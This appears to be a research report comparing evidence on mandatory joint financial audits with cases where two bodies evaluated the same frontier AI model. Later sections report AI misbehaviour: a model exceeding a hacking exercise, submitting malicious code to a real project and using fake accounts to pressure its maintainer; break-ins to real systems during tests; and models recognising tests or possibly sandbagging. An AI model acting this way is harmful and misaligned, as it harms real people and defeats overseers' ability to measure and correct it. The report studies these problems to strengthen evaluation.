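The best-known French success is the case of Vivendi Universal, a media group, in the early 2000s. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest audit firms, stayed silent about how Vivendi accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The accounting might have stood if Andersen had been the only auditor, but Salustro Reydel, the smaller joint auditor, disclosed the irregularity, and the market regulator backed Salustro.

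H3C adds that France has had fewer big accounting scandals than similar European markets. But such scandals are rare everywhere, so a difference between countries could easily be luck. Cases like Vivendi's also become famous, while a misstatement that both firms missed may never be discovered.

### Measuring audit quality without knowing the truth

Researchers cannot count the errors auditors miss, for the same reason that nobody can count missed AI capabilities. Instead, they look for signs that managers adjusted a company's profits and that the auditors allowed it.

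Researchers usually judge the quality of an audit by abnormal accruals. If a company delivers goods in December, the sale counts towards December's profit even if the customer pays in March. Such entries are called accruals, and managers can inflate profits with them, for instance by recording sales too early. Researchers estimate how far a company's accruals differ from what its sales would predict, and treat a smaller gap as a sign of a better audit.

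Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality in the context of the European blue chips*, use a version based on working capital, which is roughly stock and unpaid customer bills minus the bills the company itself owes:

abnormal accruals = working capital this year − (working capital last year ÷ sales last year) × sales this year

Suppose a company's sales rise from €100 million to €110 million and its working capital from €20 million to €25 million. If working capital had grown in proportion to sales, it would have reached €22 million. The other €3 million is abnormal, and equals 2% of the company's €150 million in total assets.

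The €3 million may have a legitimate explanation, such as the company buying extra stock because it expected prices to rise. A company can also mislead investors badly by overstating the value of a subsidiary, without changing its working capital.

Another sign is a profit just above the previous year's. Unusually many companies report tiny increases, which suggests that some managers raise the figures slightly to avoid disappointing investors. But many companies do grow by 1%, so a small increase may be genuine.

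Some studies count going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a company may not survive. These reflect the auditor's decision more directly, but an auditor who issues more of them could be missing fewer failing companies, raising more false alarms, or both. Other studies use credit ratings, which show how safe the company looks to outsiders and depend on much besides the audit.

### Denmark before and after the change

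Denmark required listed companies to have two auditors until 2005, and most had one afterwards, which allows a comparison within one country. Lesage and colleagues (2017), whose work Dijkgraaf and colleagues review, studied non-financial listed companies there from 2002 to 2010. Joint audits cost more, but Lesage and colleagues found no significant link between them and abnormal accruals, and no link with narrowly beating earnings targets.

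*From joint to single audits* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2018) compared audits by one large firm with joint audits that included one or two large firms, and found no difference in abnormal accruals either. Most of the Danish finance directors surveyed thought audit quality was the same, but they have to pay for the second firm and may not want stricter auditors.

Garcia-Blandon and colleagues object that other things changed during those years, such as a new EU rule requiring audit partners to rotate. The uneven division of work is a bigger problem. If the second firm did less than a fifth of the work at many companies, removing it took away very little checking, so quality could have stayed the same even if a full second audit would have been valuable.

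The Danish studies are therefore good evidence that a loosely worded requirement achieved little, but weak evidence about what happens when both firms do serious work. *Joint Audits* (2018) linked a more even split between the two auditors to lower quality. It also used Danish data, but from 2009 to 2012, when few companies still chose to have two auditors.

### Swedish companies that chose two auditors

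The most favourable results come from Sweden, where many companies have voluntarily hired a second auditor. Zerni and colleagues (2012) compared listed and private companies with joint audits to companies with a single auditor. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, those with two auditors had lower abnormal accruals and more conservative accounts, meaning they recognised bad news sooner than good news. They also had better credit ratings and a lower forecast risk of insolvency, but paid substantially higher fees.

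Self-selection makes the effect of voluntary joint audits hard to measure. A company that asks for a second auditor may already have owners who insist on careful accounts, or managers who want to show lenders they have nothing to hide. Its accounts would then look better even if the second auditor contributed nothing.

Zerni and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching private companies that had joint audits with similar ones that had a single large auditor, and the difference remained. Sweden had too few listed companies to match them in the same way. Matching also can't account for characteristics that researchers can't measure, such as a manager's honesty.

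The bias could be in the opposite direction in some cases. Swedish law lets a large enough minority of shareholders have a second auditor appointed, and they may be most likely to use this right when they distrust the managers. Joint audits would then be more common at companies with worse accounts, which would make the second auditor look less useful than it is.

Companies may also get some of the benefit without hiring a second firm. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* examined listed Finnish and Swedish companies where two partners led the audit. It linked having two partners to higher audit quality without higher fees, mainly when the partners worked in the same office and the audit was harder than usual. When they worked in different offices, quality was no different from that of an audit led by one partner. This counts slightly against the case for independence,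 since two people who share an office probably also share methods and habits.

### France compared with the rest of Europe

All French companies that publish consolidated accounts must have two auditors, so researchers cannot compare them with similar French companies that have one. They have to use companies in other countries, where more than the number of auditors differs. For example, French auditors serve fixed six-year terms, and France restricts the consulting work they can sell to the companies they audit.

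André and colleagues compared listed companies in France, Italy and the UK from 2007 to 2011. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, French audit fees were about 40% higher, but abnormal accruals were no different.

Garcia-Blandon and colleagues studied the largest European companies outside finance from 2009 to 2016. Their data covered 16 countries and included 2,013 yearly observations, 282 of them French. Abnormal accruals averaged 2.0% of total assets in France and 2.6% elsewhere. Adjusting for size, debt, profitability and other factors left a gap of about 0.5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

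Joint audits could still bring a sizeable improvement, because the margin of error runs from about 1.1 points lower in France to 0.1 points higher. Even a very useful second auditor might barely change the average. Suppose one company in 50 inflates its profits by 5% of its assets, and a second auditor catches half of these cases. Average abnormal accruals would fall by only 0.05 points, far too little for this study to detect.

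France did worse on the other measure. The study's estimates imply that the odds of a French company reporting a profit increase of 2% or less were about 2.4 times those of a company elsewhere. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues describe this as the first evidence linking joint audits to lower quality. The link held when they compared France only with countries that have similar legal systems, but the difference might only reflect steadier profits at French companies in those years.

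Another weakness is that the sample includes only companies that were in a stock index in September 2017. It leaves out companies that had collapsed or shrunk too much to stay in the index by then, where a missed misstatement would probably have mattered most.

A more recent comparison favours joint audits. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) studied a large sample of European companies and found that higher French audit fees went together with lower audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves seriously wrong accounts. They interpret the higher fees as a sign of extra effort, and their results for going-concern opinions also suggested better audits. The study still has to separate the effect of a second auditor from everything else that differs about France, and part of the higher fees may pay for coordination instead of closer checking.

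### Whether the choice of firms matters

Comparisons among French companies avoid the differences between countries, but they can show only which pairs of auditors do better. Much of this research concerns the Big Four, the largest international audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

In *Assessing France's joint audit requirement*, Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) examined French listed companies in 2003. Companies with one Big Four firm and one smaller firm had smaller profit-raising abnormal accruals than companies with two smaller firms, and the difference was greater for companies with two Big Four firms. But companies with more outside shareholders were also more likely to choose Big Four auditors, so the results may partly reflect the kind of company that hires them. Francis and colleagues said they did not know whether a joint audit was better than a single one.

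Lobo et al. (2013) studied what French companies disclosed about impairment tests, which check whether an asset has lost value since the company bought it. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that having two Big Four auditors did not improve these disclosures. In the published version of the study, disclosures were better when only one of the two auditors was a Big Four firm. Lobo and colleagues suggest that two Big Four firms free-ride on each other because they share any damage to their reputations, so neither has enough reason to press the company for more detail.

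Garcia-Blandon and colleagues' results slightly favour having two Big Four auditors over having one. The odds of a very small profit increase were 2.8 times as high for French companies with one Big Four auditor as for companies outside France, and 2.0 times as high for French companies with two. The difference between the two French groups is well within the margin of error.

Most of the academics Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted thought that a pair of Big Four firms probably produces the best audits. They expected quality to fall if one firm was too small to have the expertise to audit a large listed company. A newer study, *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), compares six kinds of auditor pair at 440 companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia, but like the earlier French work, it includes no single audits for comparison.

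These findings may conflict because a second firm has to be good enough to find errors and different enough from the first to find errors it missed. A second Big Four firm is more likely to be good enough, while a smaller firm may be more likely to be different enough.

### What the second firm costs

The most frequently quoted estimate is that joint audits cost 10% to 28% more for all but the largest companies. It comes from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), which compared fees as a share of revenue in 2017 at 110 large French companies with those at companies in the UK's FTSE 100 index. IFAC also found that average French fees were about twice those in Germany, Spain and Italy, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison country.

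| Source of the estimate | Extra cost of a joint audit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IFAC | 10–28% | French and British companies, 2017 |
| André and colleagues | about 40% | France compared with Italy and the UK, 2007–2011 |
| H3C | 10–30% | range of outside estimates |
| Regulators in other countries | 10–15% | general view reported by Dijkgraaf and colleagues |
| Audit firms | 5–20% | answers to a questionnaire |
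| French and Dutch companies | 20–40%, some say 50% | a small number of interviews |

Some studies found that joint audits cost no more than single audits. Francis and colleagues reported that audit fees were no higher in France than in other European countries. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite a study by Ittonen and Peni that linked voluntary joint audits in Denmark, Finland and Sweden to lower fees, although the later Dutch review found no study with that result.

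Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that Danish companies that dropped their second auditor paid lower fees only in the short term, and only where one of the two firms had dominated the joint audit. This saving looks more like an introductory discount from the remaining firm than the price of the second firm's work.

Even the highest estimates of the extra cost are far below the cost of a second complete audit, because the firms divide most of the checks. The extra money pays for tasks both firms must do, such as studying the company, reviewing each other's files and attending meetings.

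### Who gains from the requirement

Forvis Mazars, formerly Mazars, has a strong commercial interest in joint audits. It is the largest French competitor to the Big Four, and research that Dijkgraaf and colleagues review suggests that it is probably the only firm the French requirement saved as a major player. In *The Benefits of Joint Audit*, the firm promotes joint audits as the only proven way to bring new firms into the market for auditing large multinationals.

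The Big Four have the opposite interest in France. In 2018 they earned 72% of the revenue from audits of French listed companies, banks and insurers, compared with 90% across the EU. In South Africa, where the central bank requires joint audits of large banks, the Big Four are more positive about joint audits and have a larger market share in banking than in other sectors.

IFAC represents national accountancy bodies. In its summary, it calls the evidence "unclear" and warns that hiring two auditors creates more conflicts of interest with firms' consulting work, an important business for the largest firms. Its point about the evidence is fair, but the warning also serves the interests of some of its members.

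Many governments have considered joint audits mainly to increase competition. The UK competition authority recommended them in 2019 to give large companies more firms to choose from. The UK government later preferred shared audits, in which one firm signs the report on the whole group and a smaller firm audits some of its subsidiaries. Denmark now encourages joint audits by letting companies that use them keep their auditors for longer, according to Forvis Mazars' *What is joint audit*.

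### What carries over to AI evaluators

Most studies find no measurable gain in accuracy from requiring joint audits. The exceptions include the Swedish study, which self-selection could explain, and an Egyptian study by El Assy (2015), whose reliability Dijkgraaf and colleagues question because it covered only 32 companies. The new comparison by Biswas and colleagues also found an improvement, but it cannot fully separate the effect of joint audits from that of other features of France. The effect could plausibly depend on which auditors are paired, but researchers disagree about which pair is best. Any general improvement is probably modest. The effect on rare, serious misstatements remains unknown because the measures are too coarse to detect a small change in their number.

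Two AI evaluators who divided the tests and then reviewed each other's reports would be doing something close to a joint audit, and the record of joint audits gives little reason to expect much from that. Having each evaluator test the same capability with its own harness would be closer to a double audit, which none of these studies examined.

The cost estimates do not apply to that second arrangement either. Joint audits cost perhaps only 10% to 40% more than single audits because the firms avoid repeating most of the work. Two full capability evaluations could cost nearly twice as much as one, unless the evaluators shared expenses such as setting up secure access to the model.

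Denmark's experience suggests that a law requiring two AI evaluators, but setting no minimum for the second one's work, would encourage "lunch auditors" who contribute little, especially if the developer chooses and pays both. France's limits on how auditors divide hours and fees are easy to copy and check, but a rule for AI would also need to specify which tests each evaluator must run itself.

France bars joint auditors from belonging to the same network. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need to be broader, because two evaluators with different owners could still license the same test tasks and harness from one supplier.

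A requirement for two evaluators could also help new testing organisations survive, as the French rule helped Mazars. That might be worth paying for if a government worries about depending on one or two evaluators. But this benefit is separate from accuracy, and assessments could even become less accurate while the new organisations are still weak.

AI regulators could also measure the results better than audit researchers have. They could give evaluators a model known to have a particular capability, without telling them about it, and count how many find it. This would directly show how often a second evaluator catches what the first missed, at least for capabilities that someone already knows how to draw out.

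## What happened when two bodies tested the same AI model

The evidence consists of individual cases in which two or more bodies examined the same model. In most of these cases, the bodies divided the work or pooled their results, or one reviewed the other's report. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of one evaluator with two, such as an experiment that gives evaluators a model with a known capability and counts how many find it.

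Researchers could build a better study from existing reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* draws on 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Sorting these reports by model and capability would show how often two evaluators tested the same thing and whether they agreed. The paper instead examines whether companies act on the findings. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate public response that the company linked to the finding. Companies may fix problems without announcing it, so the share of findings they didn't act on is probably lower, but a second evaluator's correct finding may still not lead a company to act.

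### British and American joint tests

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share access to them. Their AI institutes carried out two joint evaluations that year, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the blog of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They published their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and that of OpenAI's o1 in December. For both models, each institute ran its own tests, chosen to complement the other's, so together they covered more than either would have alone.

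In July 2026, UK AISI and the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

One of the institutes' two tests was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model on cyber tasks a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

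The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

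That conclusion depends on a single successful run. If one institute had made only five of the ten attempts, it would have had a 50% chance of seeing no complete attack.

The assessment credits every result to both institutes together. It doesn't say whether one repeated the other's runs or whether they split the tests between them. A score would deserve more trust if both institutes had reached it separately than if one had produced it and both had signed it.

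Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, both institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Adding a second institute with the same access could not remove this limit. In July, UK AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 on its usual set of cyber tasks once the weights were public, which would provide a British result to compare with the joint one.

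### Parallel work on Anthropic's Mythos models

We found no case from 2026 in which a government institute, a private evaluator and the developer all tested the same model for the same capability. The closest is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Two outside evaluators tested it for different things.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and METR, an American nonprofit, measured how long a task the model could handle. A summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning the model would succeed about half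 the time on tasks of that length. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR was reaching the limits of its test method.

Both results pointed to a very capable model, but they answered different questions, so neither evaluator could check the other.

Anthropic, the developer, and UK AISI, a government institute, both examined the same behaviour in a later model, Mythos 5, but they were studying how the model chose to act, not what it was able to do. UK AISI had given the model a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately switched on internet access, which was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)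 reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

UK AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published on the same day in October. Anthropic examined the transcripts of all nine runs. UK AISI rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran models through it again, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

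According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both bodies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised a test. This is a fairly good argument for a second evaluator, since a reader of either report alone might have taken its explanation as settled.

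However, the two bodies were less independent than their separate reports make them appear. Both started from the same runs of one exercise. Each also had something at stake, because the institute had left the internet connection on and Anthropic had trained the model.

### The international network's exercises

The best evidence on what happens when institutes repeat each other's measurements comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are government institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes its first exercise, in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company) and Inspect, which the British institute built.

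The institutes chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare methods rather than learn about the model. One was a set of school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Only the American institute ran a third test, in fourteen languages.

| Institute | Maths problems | Reading comprehension | Prompt for the reading test |
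|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | no examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but their first results still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The three teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two details: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long the model's reasoning could be before the software cut it off.

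After the correction, the model's apparent error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three fifths of its apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up. If Singapore had been the only evaluator, its original score of 89.9% would not have looked suspicious. The institutes noticed the problem because they repeated the test, and they found its cause by comparing their records. If they had all copied one team's code at the start, they could all have reported the same wrong number.

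The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions to the model, and its F1 score was about 5 points above Singapore's and 9 above the UK's. F1 combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it included. The two lower scores correctly show how the model did with less help, and the network suggested reporting the range of scores across different prompts.

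These results come from one model and tests it had nearly mastered. Hacking or biology tests involve far more choices about tools and budgets, so two evaluators' results could well differ more there. The teams also met every week, which probably made their methods more similar than those of two evaluators who never speak.

#### Testing agents

The network held a second exercise in February 2025 and then a larger third one on agents, which are models that plan and use tools by themselves. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in the third exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarised it in July 2025, and the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, followed in January 2026.

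Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the participants mostly divided among themselves. Singapore ran the tests on the Moonshot platform. France and South Korea ran variations with other settings, and the other participants translated tasks and marked the agents' behaviour in their own languages. Two AI models also marked each run as safe or unsafe.

The AI judges disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they overlooked nuances and inconsistencies. The humans could see the AI judges' verdicts while they marked, which makes agreement more likely, so the real disagreement may be larger. Two evaluators who both relied on AI judges could easily share this leniency.

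UK AISI led the cybersecurity work, which came closer to a real second test. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They all started with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then each changed different settings.

Some of these changes mattered for only one of the two models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but barely changed the other's. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warned that a low limit could hide what a more capable model can do. An evaluator who reuses settings tuned on one model could underestimate the next model's capabilities.

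The participants also found that in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, the models had run into faults in the virtual machines, the simulated computers they worked on. The tasks could still be solved another way, which a stronger model would probably have found. If every institute uses the same faulty machines, comparing scores does not reveal the faults, but reading the transcripts can. Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the AI Office were assigned to read the transcripts in this exercise.

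### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also given second opinions on Anthropic's models without running new tests. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models pose little catastrophic risk. One part covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

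METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the outcome by saying that METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

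The reviewers had only Anthropic's account of its tests, so they could not have found a capability that those tests failed to draw out. Anthropic could also veto publication of a review. It didn't do so here, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't know whether it would have blocked a harsher one.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least four times in 2026, with different levels of access.

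| Subject of METR's review | What METR worked from | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (February report) | unredacted report and other materials | agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research (February report) | report and non-public materials | the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
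| Misalignment (August report) | internal report only | the risk was low, but the method was open to question |
| Automated research (August report) | private report and extensive non-public data | the risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

METR criticised something in all four reviews. In three of them it also gave its own overall view of the risk, and in those it did not reject Anthropic's. The first review in the table is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The sharpest criticism is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns the danger that AI takes over research and development and speeds it up beyond control. That criticism seems to have had some effect, because METR (2026) published an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.

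The most consequential disagreement came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A second evaluator is supposed to prevent a company from missing when a model reaches such a threshold.

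METR had far more access for the November review than for the October one, but this may not explain the disagreement. The two reviews covered different subjects, and METR had already criticised the research section in the spring.

The extra access also made METR's opinion harder to check. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have METR's judgement and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but they can't repeat the analysis.

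Anthropic also announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The access should let METR look for evidence that the company did not think to include in a report, but working alongside Anthropic's team every day could also lead METR to adopt some of that team's assumptions.

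Preparing records for an outside evaluator can expose an error before the evaluator examines anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

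### How two evaluators of one model can be wrong together

Evaluators from different organisations still depend on the same developer for the model, and often on the same suppliers for the tests. Each thing they share raises the correlation between their errors in the joint-miss formula.

Before a release, outside evaluators typically receive an early version of the model for a limited time, as METR did with Mythos Preview. If the developer later improves the model, or customers connect it to better tools, two careful evaluations of the early version can both be out of date. Restricted access can also limit both evaluations, as it did with Kimi K3, where neither institute could run its full set of tests.

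Filters are harder to notice. Developers add software that blocks or weakens answers on dangerous subjects, and they usually switch it off for capability tests. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, tested the American models in their Kimi K3 comparison with such safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. If a developer left one filter running and told neither evaluator, both would see weak answers and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. Using different harnesses would not help, because every prompt would pass through the same filter.

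All of this can happen without the developer intending it. According to the blog commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The gap left a safeguard weaker than the company believed, which is the reverse of a hidden filter. But it shows that a developer can be wrong about which safeguards are working, and evaluators who take its word will be wrong too, however many there are. As an easy precaution, both evaluators could send the model a few requests that a filter should block and check the responses.

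Two evaluators can also make the same errors because they share tasks and tools. Of the 158 English tasks in the network's work on fraud and data leaks, 148 were adapted from public collections, and Kenya wrote the other ten. ExploitBench, Cybench and Intercode are also public. Public tasks make results comparable, but their answers may have entered a model's training data, and then both evaluators would raise the same false alarm. Tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another. According to the same commentary, this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of automated research, so a second evaluator who repeated them would have learned almost nothing.

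Evaluators may also buy their tests from the same company. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in exercises that a single partner had built. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Two evaluators who licensed those exercises could have had the same faulty connection, and neither would have known that the model could look things up online.

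A developer that knows its model well can recommend prompts and settings that bring out more of the model's ability, and evaluators should use them. But if both evaluators use only those recommendations, they will miss whatever the developer has missed.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which could mislead every evaluator in the same way. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

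That figure comes from tests of how the model behaves when it has an opportunity to do something wrong. It does not show that the model recognises capability tests as often, or that it performs worse when it does. An ordinary hacking exercise is obviously a test, but a model can recognise that and still perform as well as it can.

The concern for capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model sandbagged whenever it recognised a test, both evaluators would give it a low score, and their agreement would seem to confirm the result. Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

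A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it reasoned that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well because it suspects a test. A second evaluator helps interpret good behaviour only if its tests are harder to recognise than the first evaluator's, for instance because it builds them from records of real work instead of the usual exercises.

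## Why two evaluators get different results from the same model

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had answered about 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published a lower result (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch's tests gave about 10%, according to Dataconomy.

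Epoch, quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), offered several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and Epoch had used an updated release of the test. The o3 released to customers also differed from the version OpenAI tested in December. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had seen most of the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the questions and could see all of them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

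Two evaluators of a dangerous capability can disagree for any of these reasons or a few others. Some causes make a score too low, some make it too high, and some lead to different scores that are both correct.

### Small budgets

Two evaluators can get different results from the same model if they set different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. A model that reaches the limit halfway through a task fails it, so a low limit reduces the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so even that result was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

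Token limits affect results most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs increases with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. No model completed "The Last Ones", the institute's 20-hour network attack, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have reported that a model couldn't carry out the attack, while one that allowed 100 million might have reported that the same model could.

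UK AISI also estimated that the best models complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate when given 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. Two evaluators with different token budgets could therefore have agreed about last year's model but disagree about this year's, even if neither changed its method.

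Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. A small token budget is therefore probably a better explanation for a gap between two evaluators' hacking scores than for a gap between their scores on written biology answers.

### Weak harnesses

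A harness can lower a score by leaving out something the model needs. On long tasks, for example, a model can lose track of what it has already learned. Some harnesses prevent this through compaction, which summarizes the earlier part of a run while keeping the relevant information. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction, so an evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model.

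The clearest measurements come from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Princeton team that runs the leaderboard had tested every model with a standard, general-purpose harness. Nicholas Carlini then tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and the team confirmed his results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

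| Anthropic model | Standard harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With the standard harness, Opus 4.5 looked worse than Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, but with Claude Code it did far better. Claude Code was also cheaper for Opus 4.5, at $87 for the full test instead of more than $150, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The finding that Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.1 is less certain, because each score comes from a single run and the nine-point gap amounts to only four of the 45 tasks.

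The Princeton team did not know why the scores changed so much. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or the standard harness may have contained detailed instructions that helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

A developer's own harness does not always help, though. METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 on its software tasks with Claude Code and with its own much simpler harness, and found no difference. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, even though it had nearly doubled the same model's score on another test. GPT-5 did slightly worse with OpenAI's harness, Codex, than with one of METR's, though this could have been chance. So an evaluator that uses a simple harness has not necessarily under-elicited the model.

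### Refusals

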